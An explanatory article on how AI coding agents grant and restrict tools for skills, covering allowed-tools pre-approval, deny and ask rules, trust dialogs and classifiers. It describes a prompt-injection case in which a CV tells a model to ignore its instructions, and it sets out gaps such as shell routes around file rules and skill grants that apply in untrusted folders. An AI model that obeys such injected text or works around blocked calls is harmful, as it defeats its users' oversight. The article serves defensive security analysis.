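# Pre-approved tools and deny rules in permission systems for AI agent skills

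## What skills, tool permissions and least privilege are

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and contact other services. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it, such as filling in PDF forms. A permission system determines which of the agent's actions go ahead, which wait for the user's approval and which never run. A skill can include an allowed-tools field, and the tools listed there run without approval. Users and organisations can also write deny rules, which block tools.

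Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, presented the skills format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard on 18 December 2025. A day later, Willison (2025) noted in *Agent Skills* that the standard's homepage already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among its adopters. By 20 December, OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of Codex, its coding agent. Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also heavily under-specified. One example was the allowed-tools field, support for which may vary between agents.

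### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, a program around the model carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request, known as a tool call, names a tool and supplies its arguments. The program is known as the host, though Anthropic calls it the harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one example. The model receives a description of each tool and, after a call, the result, but never the code that implements the tool.

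Suppose a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", an example from Anthropic. The model first requests a shell command, `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The host runs it and returns three failures. The model then requests two file reads, one for the code and one for its tests. Next it requests an edit to the code and a second run of `npm test`. All three tests pass, and the model writes a message with no tool call, which ends the loop. The user's one sentence led to five tool calls, and a larger job can chain dozens.

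The host checks each of the five calls before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code's Manual mode allows file reads without asking but requires approval for file edits and most shell commands. For `npm test`, the user sees a prompt with the command and a short description, "Run the test suite". Anthropic shows four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. If the user picks "don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule for the repository, and later test runs there raise no prompt, even in new sessions. An approval of file edits lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write rules in advance. An allow rule lets a matching call run, an ask rule forces the prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call.

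Anthropic explains that when the host blocks a call, it returns a rejection message in place of a result, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A block can therefore lead the agent to look for another way to do the same thing, even if no one intends harm. If a user answers no without a comment, however, the turn normally ends.

People now answer fewer of these prompts than described so far. In May 2026 Anthropic still labelled auto mode a research preview, but it has since become the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code. According to Anthropic, auto mode doesn't ask the user about most actions. Instead, a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, checks them in the background and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The call follows the same path as before, with the classifier deciding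 in place of the user.

In either mode, the host enforces the permission rules, not the model. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt or project file shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. An instruction never to push code to a shared repository makes a push less likely, but a deny rule that matches the push command stops it. An instruction to use a tool also does not grant permission to use it. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers, makes this point about capabilities named in a skill's guidance. However, a host may consider a separate declaration in the skill, such as allowed-tools, when deciding what to permit.

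Anthropic notes that Claude Code can run any command its user could run from the command line, including package managers and system utilities. Teaching slides from UT Austin divide control over this access into two questions, which also apply to Codex: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Permission prompts and rules mostly determine when it must ask. A sandbox restricts what it can touch, using limits on files and network access that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on a running process. These limits hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

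### What a skill contains and who writes it

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. The file starts with a header that must include a name and a description. The header can also include a licence, requirements such as network access, free-form metadata and an allowed-tools list, which the specification marks as experimental. The instructions follow the header and can be in any format. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and materials such as templates.

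Agents load a skill's contents in stages. At startup, the host gives the model only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the model identifies a skill as relevant to the task, it loads all of SKILL.md, which authors should keep under 5,000 tokens. The agent loads reference files and scripts only when a step requires them. A user can therefore install many skills while adding few tokens to the model's context at startup. The description, written by the skill's author, strongly influences when the model loads the skill.

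Anthropic illustrates the stages with its PDF skill. When a user asks for help with a form, the model matches the request to the skill's description and reads SKILL.md. That file mentions a second file, forms.md, which has instructions for filling in forms, so the model reads that too. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. The model can have the host run this script without loading the script or the PDF into its context (the text it is processing).

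This is efficient, and code gives more consistent results than a model working through the same steps in text. But it also means a script can act on the user's machine without the model or the user having read it. A permission prompt like the one for `npm test` shows the command that starts a program, not the program's contents. A user who approves the command therefore allows whatever the program does, unless a sandbox or some other control restricts it.

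A stranger may have written a skill's script. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code takes skills from the user's folder, an organisation's managed settings, plugins, the user's claude.ai account and the project's repository. A developer who copies someone else's repository and starts Claude Code inside it also gets that person's skills. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad tool access, and tells users to review a repository's allowed-tools fields before running Claude Code there.

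Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others by reading the bundled files, checking the code's dependencies, and looking for instructions to connect to outside services. This advice is sound but leaves a lot of work to the user. Staged loading lets a skill carry a practically unlimited amount of material, so a thorough audit can take a long time. Skills can also change after installation. During a session, Claude Code checks a claude.ai account for changed skills about every ten minutes and updates them, so a user who has read one version may soon be running another.

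### Prompt injection

Outsiders can influence the model without writing a skill. In prompt injection, the model mistakes text in material the agent reads for instructions. David C describes an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate, which the model may obey. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, without the strict separation between commands and data that a database can enforce, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent these attacks. He advises limiting the system's actions through safeguards that do not themselves rely on a language model, and planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct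 access to the system's tools.

The host loads a skill's instructions for the model to follow, so a hostile skill does not need to disguise them. This makes the permissions around the skill even more important.

### Least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

Security engineers faced a version of this problem half a century ago, when many people began to share one computer and run programs on it that could reach each other's data. Because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for shared computers, offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three of them recur in the debate on agent tools.

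Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed for the job. For example, a skill that summarises recent changes to a project needs to read those changes but does not need network access. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects that a privilege has led to harm.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, systems "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, so access is denied unless something permits it. Claude Code applies this principle in Manual mode by asking for approval when it cannot fully parse a shell command, rather than assuming the command is harmless. The reason for the principle is that a mistake in a list of permitted things tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake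 in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. By this reasoning, deny rules are a useful addition to a list of permissions but a poor substitute for one.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Claude Code's file rules do not achieve this on their own. They cover its built-in file tools and the file commands it recognises in the shell, but not a script that opens files itself, as Anthropic acknowledges. The University of Vermont describes the file tools and the shell as two paths to the same files, and cautions that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. When Xia and colleagues applied their own design requirements to two other agent products, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, they found a shell route that the rules for file tools did not cover.

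Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Pre-approval, a grant made in advance that lets matching tool calls run without a prompt, is similar to such schemes. The host still compares each call with its rules, but it relies on a judgement that a person made before knowing what the particular call would be for.

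Another of the eight principles is that protection should be easy to use, so that people routinely apply it correctly. Someone who has to answer dozens of prompts in an afternoon may stop reading them, a problem known as prompt fatigue in the slides from UT Austin. Pre-approving a few well-chosen commands could leave the user with more attention for the remaining prompts.

Choosing those commands well is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program. The designer of a payroll program can work out beforehand what its one job requires. An agent gets a new job with every request, in everyday language, and discovers many of the steps only as it works. A skill's author who lists its tools in advance therefore has to guess what all future users will need. Listing too many tools creates over-privilege, which is access beyond what the user's current task permits or needs, while listing too few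 brings back the permission prompts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK named privilege escalation as one of the risks in their joint guidance on agentic AI (CISA, 2026).

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Vendor documentation describes how a product should behave, and it is often the only public source that explains what a given rule or field is for. However, it doesn't show whether the product actually behaves that way, and it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic, for example, ties several of the behaviours it documents to particular versions of Claude Code.

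Theory can supply guarantees that hold under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't show whether a real system meets those conditions. For example, Saltzer and Schroeder describe a computer that completely isolates its users from one another by having the hardware check every memory reference. The isolation holds as long as the program that controls those checks works correctly and users' programs cannot alter the tables the controlling program relies on.

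In experiments, researchers test a system on tasks or attacks they have chosen and count the outcomes. A high rate of blocked attacks is good evidence about similar attacks, but it cannot prove that no other attack would succeed. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the designer must show that the system anticipates every possible threat.

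Field data, such as counts of published skills, usage logs, surveys and incident reports, provide evidence of practice outside the laboratory. Xia and colleagues distinguish between a skill as a stored file and a skill in use, which helps in interpreting these data. A published file that lists a powerful tool is evidence of what its author asked for. Records of actual runs are needed to learn whether any host honoured the list or any agent called the tool, and even a record that the model read the instructions does not establish that it followed them. Incident reports are more direct evidence of real harm, but they cover only harm that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

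## How a skill's pre-approved tools work, according to the documentation

The Agent Skills specification defines `allowed-tools` as an optional header field containing a space-separated string of tools that are "pre-approved to run". Its example is `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`. Bash runs shell commands, git records versions of a project's files, and jq processes structured data. The text in brackets limits an entry to commands of a certain form. Read has no brackets, so it covers the whole tool.

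The field is still experimental, and the specification leaves each host to decide how long the approval lasts, whether anyone has to agree to it, what happens to tools that are not on the list, and what the notation in brackets means. Two hosts can therefore support the field but treat the same line differently, so an author has to read each host's documentation to learn what the line will do. The account of Claude Code below follows Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026.

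### One turn in Claude Code

In Claude Code, the listed tools run without a permission prompt during the turn that invokes the skill, and the grant ends when the user sends the next message. A turn starts with a user's message and lasts until the agent stops working on it. The grant continues after the skill's own steps are finished, so if a user asks for a commit and a bug fix in the same message, the commit commands remain pre-approved while the agent works on the bug.

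The skill's instructions stay in the conversation after the grant expires at the end of the turn. If Claude Code has to summarise a long conversation, it puts back the first 5,000 tokens of each recently invoked skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total. An agent can therefore still be following a skill long after losing the permissions that came with it.

Anthropic's example is a skill called "commit". Its header pre-approves `git add`, which selects changes, `git commit`, which records them, and `git status`, which lists them. Suppose a user in Manual mode, with no permission rules of their own, types `/commit`. When the agent has finished, the user writes "Now commit the documentation changes too". The host would treat the agent's requests like this:

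| Command the agent requests | First message, `/commit` | Second message, in plain words |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `git status` | Runs | Runs |
| `git add` | Runs | Prompt |
| `git commit` | Runs | Prompt |
| `git push` | Prompt | Prompt |

After the second message, the model still has the instructions and will probably go through the same steps, but the host now asks for approval before the model stages or commits anything. If the user had typed `/commit` again, the grant would have applied to the second turn as well. The skill's entry for `git status` adds little, because that command is in Claude Code's built-in set of read-only commands, which normally run without approval.

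`git push` sends the recorded changes to a shared server. It isn't on the skill's list, but the model can still request it in either turn, and the host handles the request as it would without the skill. The user has no rule for pushes, so the host asks for approval. Anthropic states that the field does not restrict which tools are available. In effect, the list is a set of allow rules that expire after one turn, and the user's deny and ask rules override it. For approval that lasts a whole session, Anthropic tells users to add allow rules to their settings.

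By default, both the user and the model can invoke a skill, so a grant can begin partway through a turn without the user having chosen the skill. The "commit" skill prevents this with another header line, `disable-model-invocation: true`. If the model tries to invoke it anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to reproduce the skill's steps by other means. However, if the user writes `/commit` in the middle of a sentence, the model is allowed to run the skill for that message and judges from the wording whether the user wanted that.

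The rule is less clear for skills that run in a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. A skill's author requests this with the line `context: fork`. By default the subagent works in the background, so the user may well send another message before it finishes. Anthropic's statement that the grant clears at the next message does not make clear whether the subagent then loses its permissions mid-task.

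### Broad and narrow grants

In a pattern for shell commands, `*` stands for any text, including spaces, so how much a grant covers depends mostly on the words before the first asterisk. Anthropic explains that `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that show a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` allows every git command, including pushes. The specification's example, `Bash(git:*)`, means the same as `Bash(git *)` in Claude Code. An author who copies it into a skill that only summarises recent changes pre-approves much more than the skill needs.

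Some of Anthropic's examples also have broad pre-approvals. The "pr-summary" skill summarises a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project on GitHub. It uses `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, to fetch the changes, the comments and the names of the changed files. Its header lists `Bash(gh *)`, which pre-approves every `gh` command. Two narrower entries, `Bash(gh pr diff *)` and `Bash(gh pr view *)`, would cover everything the skill fetches.

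The difference is larger for scripts. One of Anthropic's example skills uses a Python script to draw an interactive map of a project's files, and the skill's header pre-approves `Bash(python3 *)`. This pattern matches the skill's script and other commands that start with `python3`, including one that runs a program the model has just written, so the user has approved arbitrary Python code for that turn.

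Another of Anthropic's examples, "render-chart", does the same kind of job with a much smaller grant:

`allowed-tools: Bash(${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/render.sh *)`

Claude Code replaces the variable with the path to the skill's folder in both the header and the instructions. The command in the instructions then matches the pre-approved pattern exactly, so the script runs without a prompt. Other scripts still go through the normal checks. An author who wants to follow least privilege should generally choose this form, which takes no more effort to write.

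Even a narrow grant has limits as a safeguard. The pattern identifies the script by its location, not its contents, so if someone changes the script, the new version runs under the same approval. The final asterisk also allows any arguments. A permitted program can also start other programs. Git, for example, can run scripts called hooks at certain points, such as just before a commit. Because of this risk, Claude Code requires approval when a command moves to a different directory and then runs git there.

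Claude Code narrows some grants by how it reads commands. It splits a compound command into its parts and requires permission for each one. During a `/commit` turn, `git add . && npm test` still raises a permission prompt because the skill's list doesn't cover `npm test`. If a `git commit` command redirects its output to a file, the pattern for `git commit` doesn't cover that file, and Claude Code checks it separately. A pattern such as `Bash(find *)` also doesn't approve a `find` command that deletes the files it finds.

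For some programs that run other commands, such as `docker exec`, Claude Code doesn't separate the inner command from the outer one, so a wildcard after the program covers any command that follows. Anthropic advises writing a specific rule for each inner command.

### Commands that run while a skill loads

Most tool calls begin with a request from the model, but a skill can also have commands run before the model reads it. In Claude Code, an author can mark a shell command in the skill's instructions. When the user or the model invokes the skill, the host runs the command and replaces it with the output, so the model receives only the finished text. In Anthropic's example of a skill that summarises uncommitted work, the host runs `git diff HEAD` and inserts the current changes into the instructions. This saves a step and means the model does not have to infer what has changed.

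Claude Code checks each of these injected commands against the permission rules, without ever prompting the user for permission. If a deny rule matches, it cancels the whole skill invocation. Outside auto mode, it also cancels the invocation if the check returns anything other than "allow", even if the rule would normally prompt the user. The skill's instructions then never reach the model, whereas after an ordinary blocked call the model can try another approach.

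In auto mode, a command that would otherwise need approval usually doesn't stop the skill from loading. The model gets an instruction to run the command first, and that call goes through the usual background checks.

Outside auto mode, an injected command runs only if something permits it, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. But the permission can come from the skill's own allowed-tools, which Anthropic suggests using to stop an unmatched command from aborting the invocation. One author can write both the command and its approval, and the user sees no prompt between invoking the skill and the command running. The user's own deny and ask rules still apply, but only if the user wrote them beforehand.

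Some skills with injected commands don't need a grant. The one that runs `git diff HEAD` has no `allowed-tools` line because Claude Code treats read-only git commands as safe to run without approval. The pull-request skill deserves some care because its `allowed-tools` line pre-approves every `gh` command in the same invocation that fetches comments, which may include text by people the user doesn't know.

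Claude Code inserts the fetched text without scanning it for further commands, so a comment cannot directly make the host run anything. But the model still reads the comment, so a prompt injection there could still influence it. Anthropic's example is partly protected because it runs in a subagent called Explore, which has read-only tools. An author who copied the broad grant into an ordinary skill would not have that protection.

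Users and organisations can turn off injected commands with the `disableSkillShellExecution` setting, which replaces each one with a fixed notice. The setting does not affect skills that come with Claude Code or that an organisation deploys through managed settings. When Claude Code downloads a skill from a user's claude.ai account, it runs the skill's injected commands in cloud sessions, which run in an isolated container, but never on the user's own machine. The skill's allowed-tools list applies in every kind of session, unless the organisation accepts only managed permission rules.

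Docker's *Skills* describes a different solution, used by a host called Docker Agent. When the agent loads a skill that contains injected commands, Docker Agent turns them into ordinary shell tool calls and sends them through its normal approval process. The user usually sees a prompt unless the policy already allows the command. If the user refuses, an error note replaces the command and the rest of the skill still loads. When a user invokes the skill directly by name, there is no tool call to attach a prompt to, so Docker Agent skips the commands and reports that it did. It also skips them in any skill it fetched over the network.

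Docker's approach lets the user approve or reject each command just before it would run. However, it interrupts the user more often, and some skills reach the model without information that their authors expected it to have. Claude Code's approach allows skills that people have checked to run with fewer interruptions, but it relies on someone having checked them.

### Trust in a project's folder

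A repository can include permissions in at least two forms: allow rules in the project's settings file and allowed-tools lists in its skills. Claude Code treats the two differently. It applies a project's allow rules only after workspace trust, the user's one-time acceptance that a project folder may apply its own configuration. According to Anthropic, the trust dialog lists the rules for the user to review first. The project's deny and ask rules take effect without that step because they can only restrict the agent.

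Anthropic states that Claude Code applies a project skill's allowed-tools list even if the user has never trusted the workspace folder, including in `-p` runs. These are non-interactive sessions, the kind that scripts and automated jobs start, and they never show the trust dialog.

A repository owner who wants agents to build the project without prompts might put `Bash(npm run build)` in the project's settings. When Claude Code runs with `-p` in an untrusted folder, it skips that rule and prints a warning. If the owner puts the same entry in a skill's header instead, it takes effect as soon as the skill is in use, without waiting for the user to trust the folder.

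The short lifetime of a skill's grant is a reason to treat the skill more leniently than an allow rule in the project's settings, but a weak reason to skip the review altogether. The grant lasts for one turn and begins only when someone or something invokes the skill, while the allow rule applies throughout every session in the project. This limits how often a bad grant can do harm, but a single command can be enough to delete files or send data elsewhere. The model can also invoke most skills on its own, guided by a description that the repository's owner wrote.

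Claude Code generally takes a file's origin into account, but not for the allowed-tools list of a plain project skill. It normally treats a project's local settings file as the user's own and doesn't require the trust step for its allow rules. But if git tracks the file, which suggests that it came with the repository, Claude Code doesn't apply those rules until the user trusts the folder. A project's skill folder can also be a plugin, a package that may include its own agents and connections to outside services. Claude Code loads the folder as a plugin only after the user has accepted the trust dialog.

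In an interactive session, the user will often see the trust dialog before doing any work in a new repository. Anthropic describes the dialog as a review of what the project's settings would activate and doesn't mention skills' tool lists, so the dialog helps less than it might seem. People who run automated jobs on other people's repositories are more exposed because they get no dialog.

Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review a repository's allowed-tools fields have to look beyond the main skills folder. According to Anthropic, skills in a subdirectory load the first time the agent reads or edits a file there, and command files, an older format for the same purpose, also accept the field. For a `-p` run in an unfamiliar repository, the `--bare` option makes Claude Code ignore the project's skills and commands, although some of the project's other settings still apply. Organisations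 can also use managed settings to make Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills.

### The same field in other hosts

Microsoft's *Agent Skills* documents Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers who build their own agents. It repeats the specification's definition of allowed-tools almost word for word. It also describes a separate option that developers can turn on to require human approval before any script runs. The agent then pauses and returns a request with the script's name and arguments. If the person declines, the agent is told and can respond accordingly.

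A skill's author writes the tool list, but the developer of the application decides whether scripts need approval. The developer also has to supply the program that runs file-based scripts, and Microsoft advises adding a sandbox and a list of permitted scripts before using such a program in production. The same skill may therefore produce quite different approval prompts in an application built with Agent Framework than in Claude Code, even though the documentation for both uses the word "pre-approved".

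Copilot CLI, GitHub's agent for the terminal, has a default much like Claude Code's Manual mode. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that the agent can search, read files and run read-only shell commands automatically, but needs explicit approval to edit files, access URLs or run destructive commands. Under this default, pre-approval would matter mainly for edits, URL access and destructive commands. The default alone doesn't show how Copilot CLI treats a skill's allowed-tools list.

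Docker Agent uses the allowed-tools field to restrict the tools of a skill that runs in a subagent. Such a skill normally inherits all the tools of the agent that started it. If the skill has an allowed-tools list, Docker Agent keeps only the inherited tools whose names match an entry and hides the rest. In Docker's example, a skill called "audit" lists three tools, for reading files, listing a directory and showing a directory tree. While it runs, the subagent has no shell and cannot write files through the inherited tools. In Claude Code, a list of reading tools would leave the shell and editing tools as available as before.

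Docker describes this as the field that Claude Code uses, now "enforced" for such skills "rather than merely recorded". The field has the same name in Docker Agent and Claude Code but a different effect. This matters because Docker Agent looks for skills in several standard places, including the `.claude/skills` folders that Claude Code uses, so both hosts may load the same file.

The pull-request skill runs in a subagent and lists `Bash(gh *)`. In Claude Code, this entry allows any `gh` command to run without a prompt. Docker Agent would look for inherited tools with a matching name. Docker's examples use names such as `read_file` and `list_directory`, so the entry may match nothing and leave the subagent without any inherited tools. The specification also calls for a space-separated string, while Docker documents a comma-separated string or a list in YAML, the notation used in skill headers.

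Docker Agent's `allowed-tools` filter doesn't apply to tools added through a second field, `toolsets`, which adds groups of tools defined in the user's configuration. For skills fetched from GitHub, Docker Agent ignores `toolsets` but still applies `allowed-tools`, so these skills can limit the tools they inherit but can't add more. Claude Code similarly applies a project's deny rules immediately but holds back its allow rules.

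### When an author reads the field as a limit

The name "allowed-tools" can mislead readers into thinking that a skill can't use any other tools, and at least two published guides for Claude Code make this mistake. Correctless' *Disallowed-Tools Frontmatter*, part of the documentation for a collection of skills, describes the field as a whitelist and states that unlisted tools are unavailable. A guide to permissions on Smithery says that skills can use allowed-tools to restrict access, and gives the example of a skill called "safe-reader" that lists only Read, Grep and Glob, which are tools for reading and searching files. Two examples can't show how common the mistake is, but both guides are specifically about permissions.

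It is unclear whether Anthropic's earlier documentation encouraged this reading. The undated *Agent Skills Spec* on a third-party mirror appears to be an early version of the standard. It already defines the field as a list of tools "pre-approved to run" and notes that only Claude Code supported it at the time. If the copy is genuine, the pre-approval definition predates other hosts' adoption of the field, but Claude Code's own guides could still have used different wording.

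An author who makes this mistake ends up with a skill that is less safe than it looks, because in Claude Code "safe-reader" can still lead to edits and shell commands. In Manual mode, Claude Code would prompt the user before most of them, but not before edits if the user had already allowed those for the session. The list may even widen the agent's access slightly. Claude Code already lets the agent read files in its working directories without asking, but the Read entry could remove a prompt for files elsewhere on the machine.

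Claude Code has a separate field for removing tools, disallowed-tools, which Correctless dates to version 2.1.150. Correctless added it to 12 skills that should never edit source files, and describes it as a second layer of protection on top of allowed-tools. According to Anthropic, however, allowed-tools does not remove any tools.

Like a grant, the restriction ends when the user sends the next message. A skill whose instructions forbid editing may remain in the conversation for the rest of the session, but the editing tools are available again after the first turn. If a skill removes only the editing tools, a shell command can still write to a file. Anthropic recommends deny rules in settings to block a tool across all skills and prompts.

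Claude Code ignores any field name in a skill's header that it does not recognise, and reports no error. Someone will probably notice a misspelled `allowed-tools`, because the usual prompts return, but a misspelled `disallowed-tools` leaves the tools it was meant to block available, and nothing looks wrong. A syntax error in the header also leaves those tools available, because Claude Code then loads the instructions with none of the fields set. Anthropic's `claude plugin validate` command finds headers with such syntax errors.

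An author also can't simply add `disallowed-tools` to a skill meant for several hosts. The field is specific to Claude Code, and the specification has no field for removing tools. Uploading a skill with this field to claude.ai fails with an error.

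## How deny rules and settings limit a skill, according to the documentation

A skill's author writes its header, but the user, the project's maintainers and the organisation write the settings. Claude Code checks the deny and ask rules in those settings before it considers which tools the skill pre-approves.

### The order of the checks

When the model requests a tool call, Claude Code decides what to do with it in this order:

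1. If any deny rule matches the call, Claude Code blocks it.
2. Otherwise, if any ask rule matches, Claude Code prompts the user.
3. Otherwise, if an allow rule or the skill's grant matches, the call runs.
4. Otherwise, the permission mode decides.

The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a user denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists what is in storage. An allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule or an ask rule, so Claude Code blocks the listing command too.

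This makes the rules fairly easy to audit. Once someone has found a deny rule that matches a command, they can ignore every allow rule and skill header that mentions the command. But a user cannot combine a deny rule with an allow rule to block all AWS commands except one.

In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses every call that would otherwise raise a prompt. If a user in that mode allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)` and nothing allows the other AWS commands, that is the only AWS command that runs. Access then depends on permission rather than exclusion, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. But the mode also refuses everything else that would need approval, which makes it awkward for interactive work. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it for scripts and automated jobs.

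### A worked example

Suppose a skill's header contains `Bash(git *)`, which pre-approves every git command. The user's own settings deny `Bash(git push *)`, and the organisation's managed settings have an ask rule for `Bash(git commit *)`. In Manual mode, during the turn that invokes the skill, Claude Code would treat four commands like this:

| Command | Deny rule | Ask rule | Skill's grant | Outcome |
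| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `git add` | No match | No match | Match | Runs |
| `git commit` | No match | Match | Not reached | Prompt |
| `git push` | Match | Not reached | Not reached | Blocked |
| `npm test` | No match | No match | No match | Prompt, because of the mode |

The skill's broad grant changes the outcome for only one of these four commands, `git add`. Users can't remove the prompt for commits by adding an allow rule for `git commit`, because the ask rule takes precedence and is in managed settings, which users can't edit.

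If a deny rule matches one part of a joined command, Claude Code blocks the whole call. For example, if a rule denies `git push` and the model requests `git add . && git push`, neither command runs, though the model can request `git add .` again separately.

The permission mode matters most for `npm test`. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the command in place of the user. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses it. In bypassPermissions mode, the command runs without review. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

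The push stays blocked in all of these modes. The commit still prompts the user in auto mode and even in bypassPermissions mode, while dontAsk mode refuses it without prompting. Anthropic's *Settings reference* describes a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that also replaces prompts with refusals, so an unattended session doesn't stop to wait for an answer. A repository cannot switch this setting on for the user.

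In auto mode, a shell command that matches an allow rule usually skips the classifier. Anthropic warns that such a command can then run with a destructive argument that the rule's author did not anticipate. Claude Code suspends the riskiest allow rules in this mode, such as those that allow all shell commands or all Python commands. With the `autoMode.classifyAllShell` setting, it suspends every allow rule for the shell, so the classifier checks every shell command.

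### Denying a tool or a pattern

A deny rule can name a whole tool or only some uses of it. If a user denies `Bash` or the equivalent `Bash(*)`, Claude Code removes the shell tool from the model's context. If the user denies `Bash(rm *)`, which covers the standard command for deleting files, the model can still use the shell, but Claude Code blocks any call that matches the rule.

If a model's shell is only restricted, the restriction may not become apparent until a call fails, and the model may then try another way to get the same result. Removing the shell is a stronger measure because the model has to plan without it from the start, but this also disables every skill that depends on a shell command. For example, the "render-chart" skill from Anthropic's documentation would be unable to run its script, even though its header pre-approves that script.

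Deny and ask rules can also match the value of a single parameter in a tool call. For example, a user can stop the agent from starting subagents that run on a particular model. Anthropic does not offer this for allow rules, because a call with one acceptable value may still be unsafe in other ways.

The same caution shows up in several other places. Claude Code generally interprets deny rules broadly and allow rules narrowly:

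| Situation | Allow rule | Deny rule |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A shell command has several parts | Every part must qualify | One matching part is enough |
| A pattern such as `src/**` names one folder | Covers only that folder directly under the current directory | Covers folders of that name at any depth below it |
| A path goes through a symbolic link, a file that points to another | Both the link and its target must match | Either match is enough |
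| A path is not usable as a pattern | Approves nothing | Still protects that exact path |
| A wildcard stands for the tool's name | Works only for the tools of one named outside service | Works for any tools |

In all five cases, a doubtful match leads to a prompt or a refusal rather than automatic approval. This is sensible, but it only helps with calls that resemble an existing rule, so it doesn't protect against a dangerous command that nobody thought to deny.

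The only way to make an exception to a deny rule for files is in the deny list itself. A user can deny `Read(*.env)`, which protects files that often hold passwords and keys, and add `Read(!sample.env)` after it to keep a harmless sample file readable. An exception applies only to earlier rules from the same source, so a repository's settings can't restore access to a file that the user's settings deny.

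### Rules from several settings files

Claude Code reads permission rules from four kinds of settings file. User settings apply to all of one person's projects, project settings come with a repository, local settings hold one person's choices for one project, and managed settings come from the organisation. Users can also add rules for a single session on the command line with `--allowedTools` and `--disallowedTools`. These options are separate from the similarly named fields in a skill's header.

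Claude Code combines the rules from all these sources and applies them in the order deny, ask, allow, so a deny rule holds wherever it comes from. If either the user or the project denies a command, Claude Code blocks it, even if the other allows it. `--allowedTools` can't override a managed deny rule, though `--disallowedTools` can add restrictions to the managed ones.

The user, the project's maintainer and the organisation can each remove permissions from a skill's grant, and none of them can restore what another has removed. In the worked example, a maintainer could deny `git add` in the project's settings, and the skill could then no longer stage changes, even if the user and the organisation had no objection. One party's mistaken restriction can therefore inconvenience everyone else. That seems acceptable, since the opposite arrangement would let a repository's owner loosen the rules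 on a stranger's machine.

Two newer settings follow the same one-way pattern. One, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, stops Claude Code's file tools from reading anything outside the session's working directories, in every mode. It takes effect if any settings file turns it on, so a repository can turn it on but can't turn it off for a user who has enabled it. No allow rule overrides it. Without this setting, the Read entry in the "safe-reader" skill could remove the prompt for reading files elsewhere on the machine.

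A companion setting does the same for writes. It also stops the file tools from editing Claude Code's own settings files, because an edit there could remove the block. It does not restrict what shell commands write.

### When only the organisation's rules count

Organisations can use a managed setting called `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` to make Claude Code ignore the permission rules in user, project and local settings, ignore `--allowedTools`, and stop offering to remember approvals. From version 2.1.282, Claude Code with this setting also ignores the `allowed-tools` field in skills from a repository or from the user's personal folder, including skills downloaded from claude.ai. Earlier versions still apply those grants.

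Skills that the organisation deploys through managed settings and skills that come with Claude Code keep their pre-approvals. A skill's disallowed-tools list still applies wherever the skill comes from, because the list can only restrict tool use. Developers can run `/status` to see which skills have lost their pre-approvals so far in the session.

This setting is stricter than ordinary managed rules in most respects, but it also removes the user's own deny rules. If the organisation in the worked example turned it on, and the skill were in the user's personal folder, the results in Manual mode would be:

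| Command | Before | With managed rules only |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `git add` | Runs | Prompt |
| `git commit` | Prompt | Prompt |
| `git push` | Blocked | Prompt |
| `npm test` | Prompt | Prompt |

Under the setting, neither the skill's grant nor the user's rule against pushes applies any longer. `git add` therefore needs approval, and a push that used to be blocked can now go ahead if approved. In auto mode, the classifier would decide whether to allow the push. An organisation that adopts the setting should therefore ask its developers which deny rules they rely on and copy the important ones into managed settings. Individual users can still add `--disallowedTools` rules for a session.

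The setting can also stop skills from loading if they relied on their own headers to approve their injected commands. Those commands then need a managed allow rule, at least outside auto mode.

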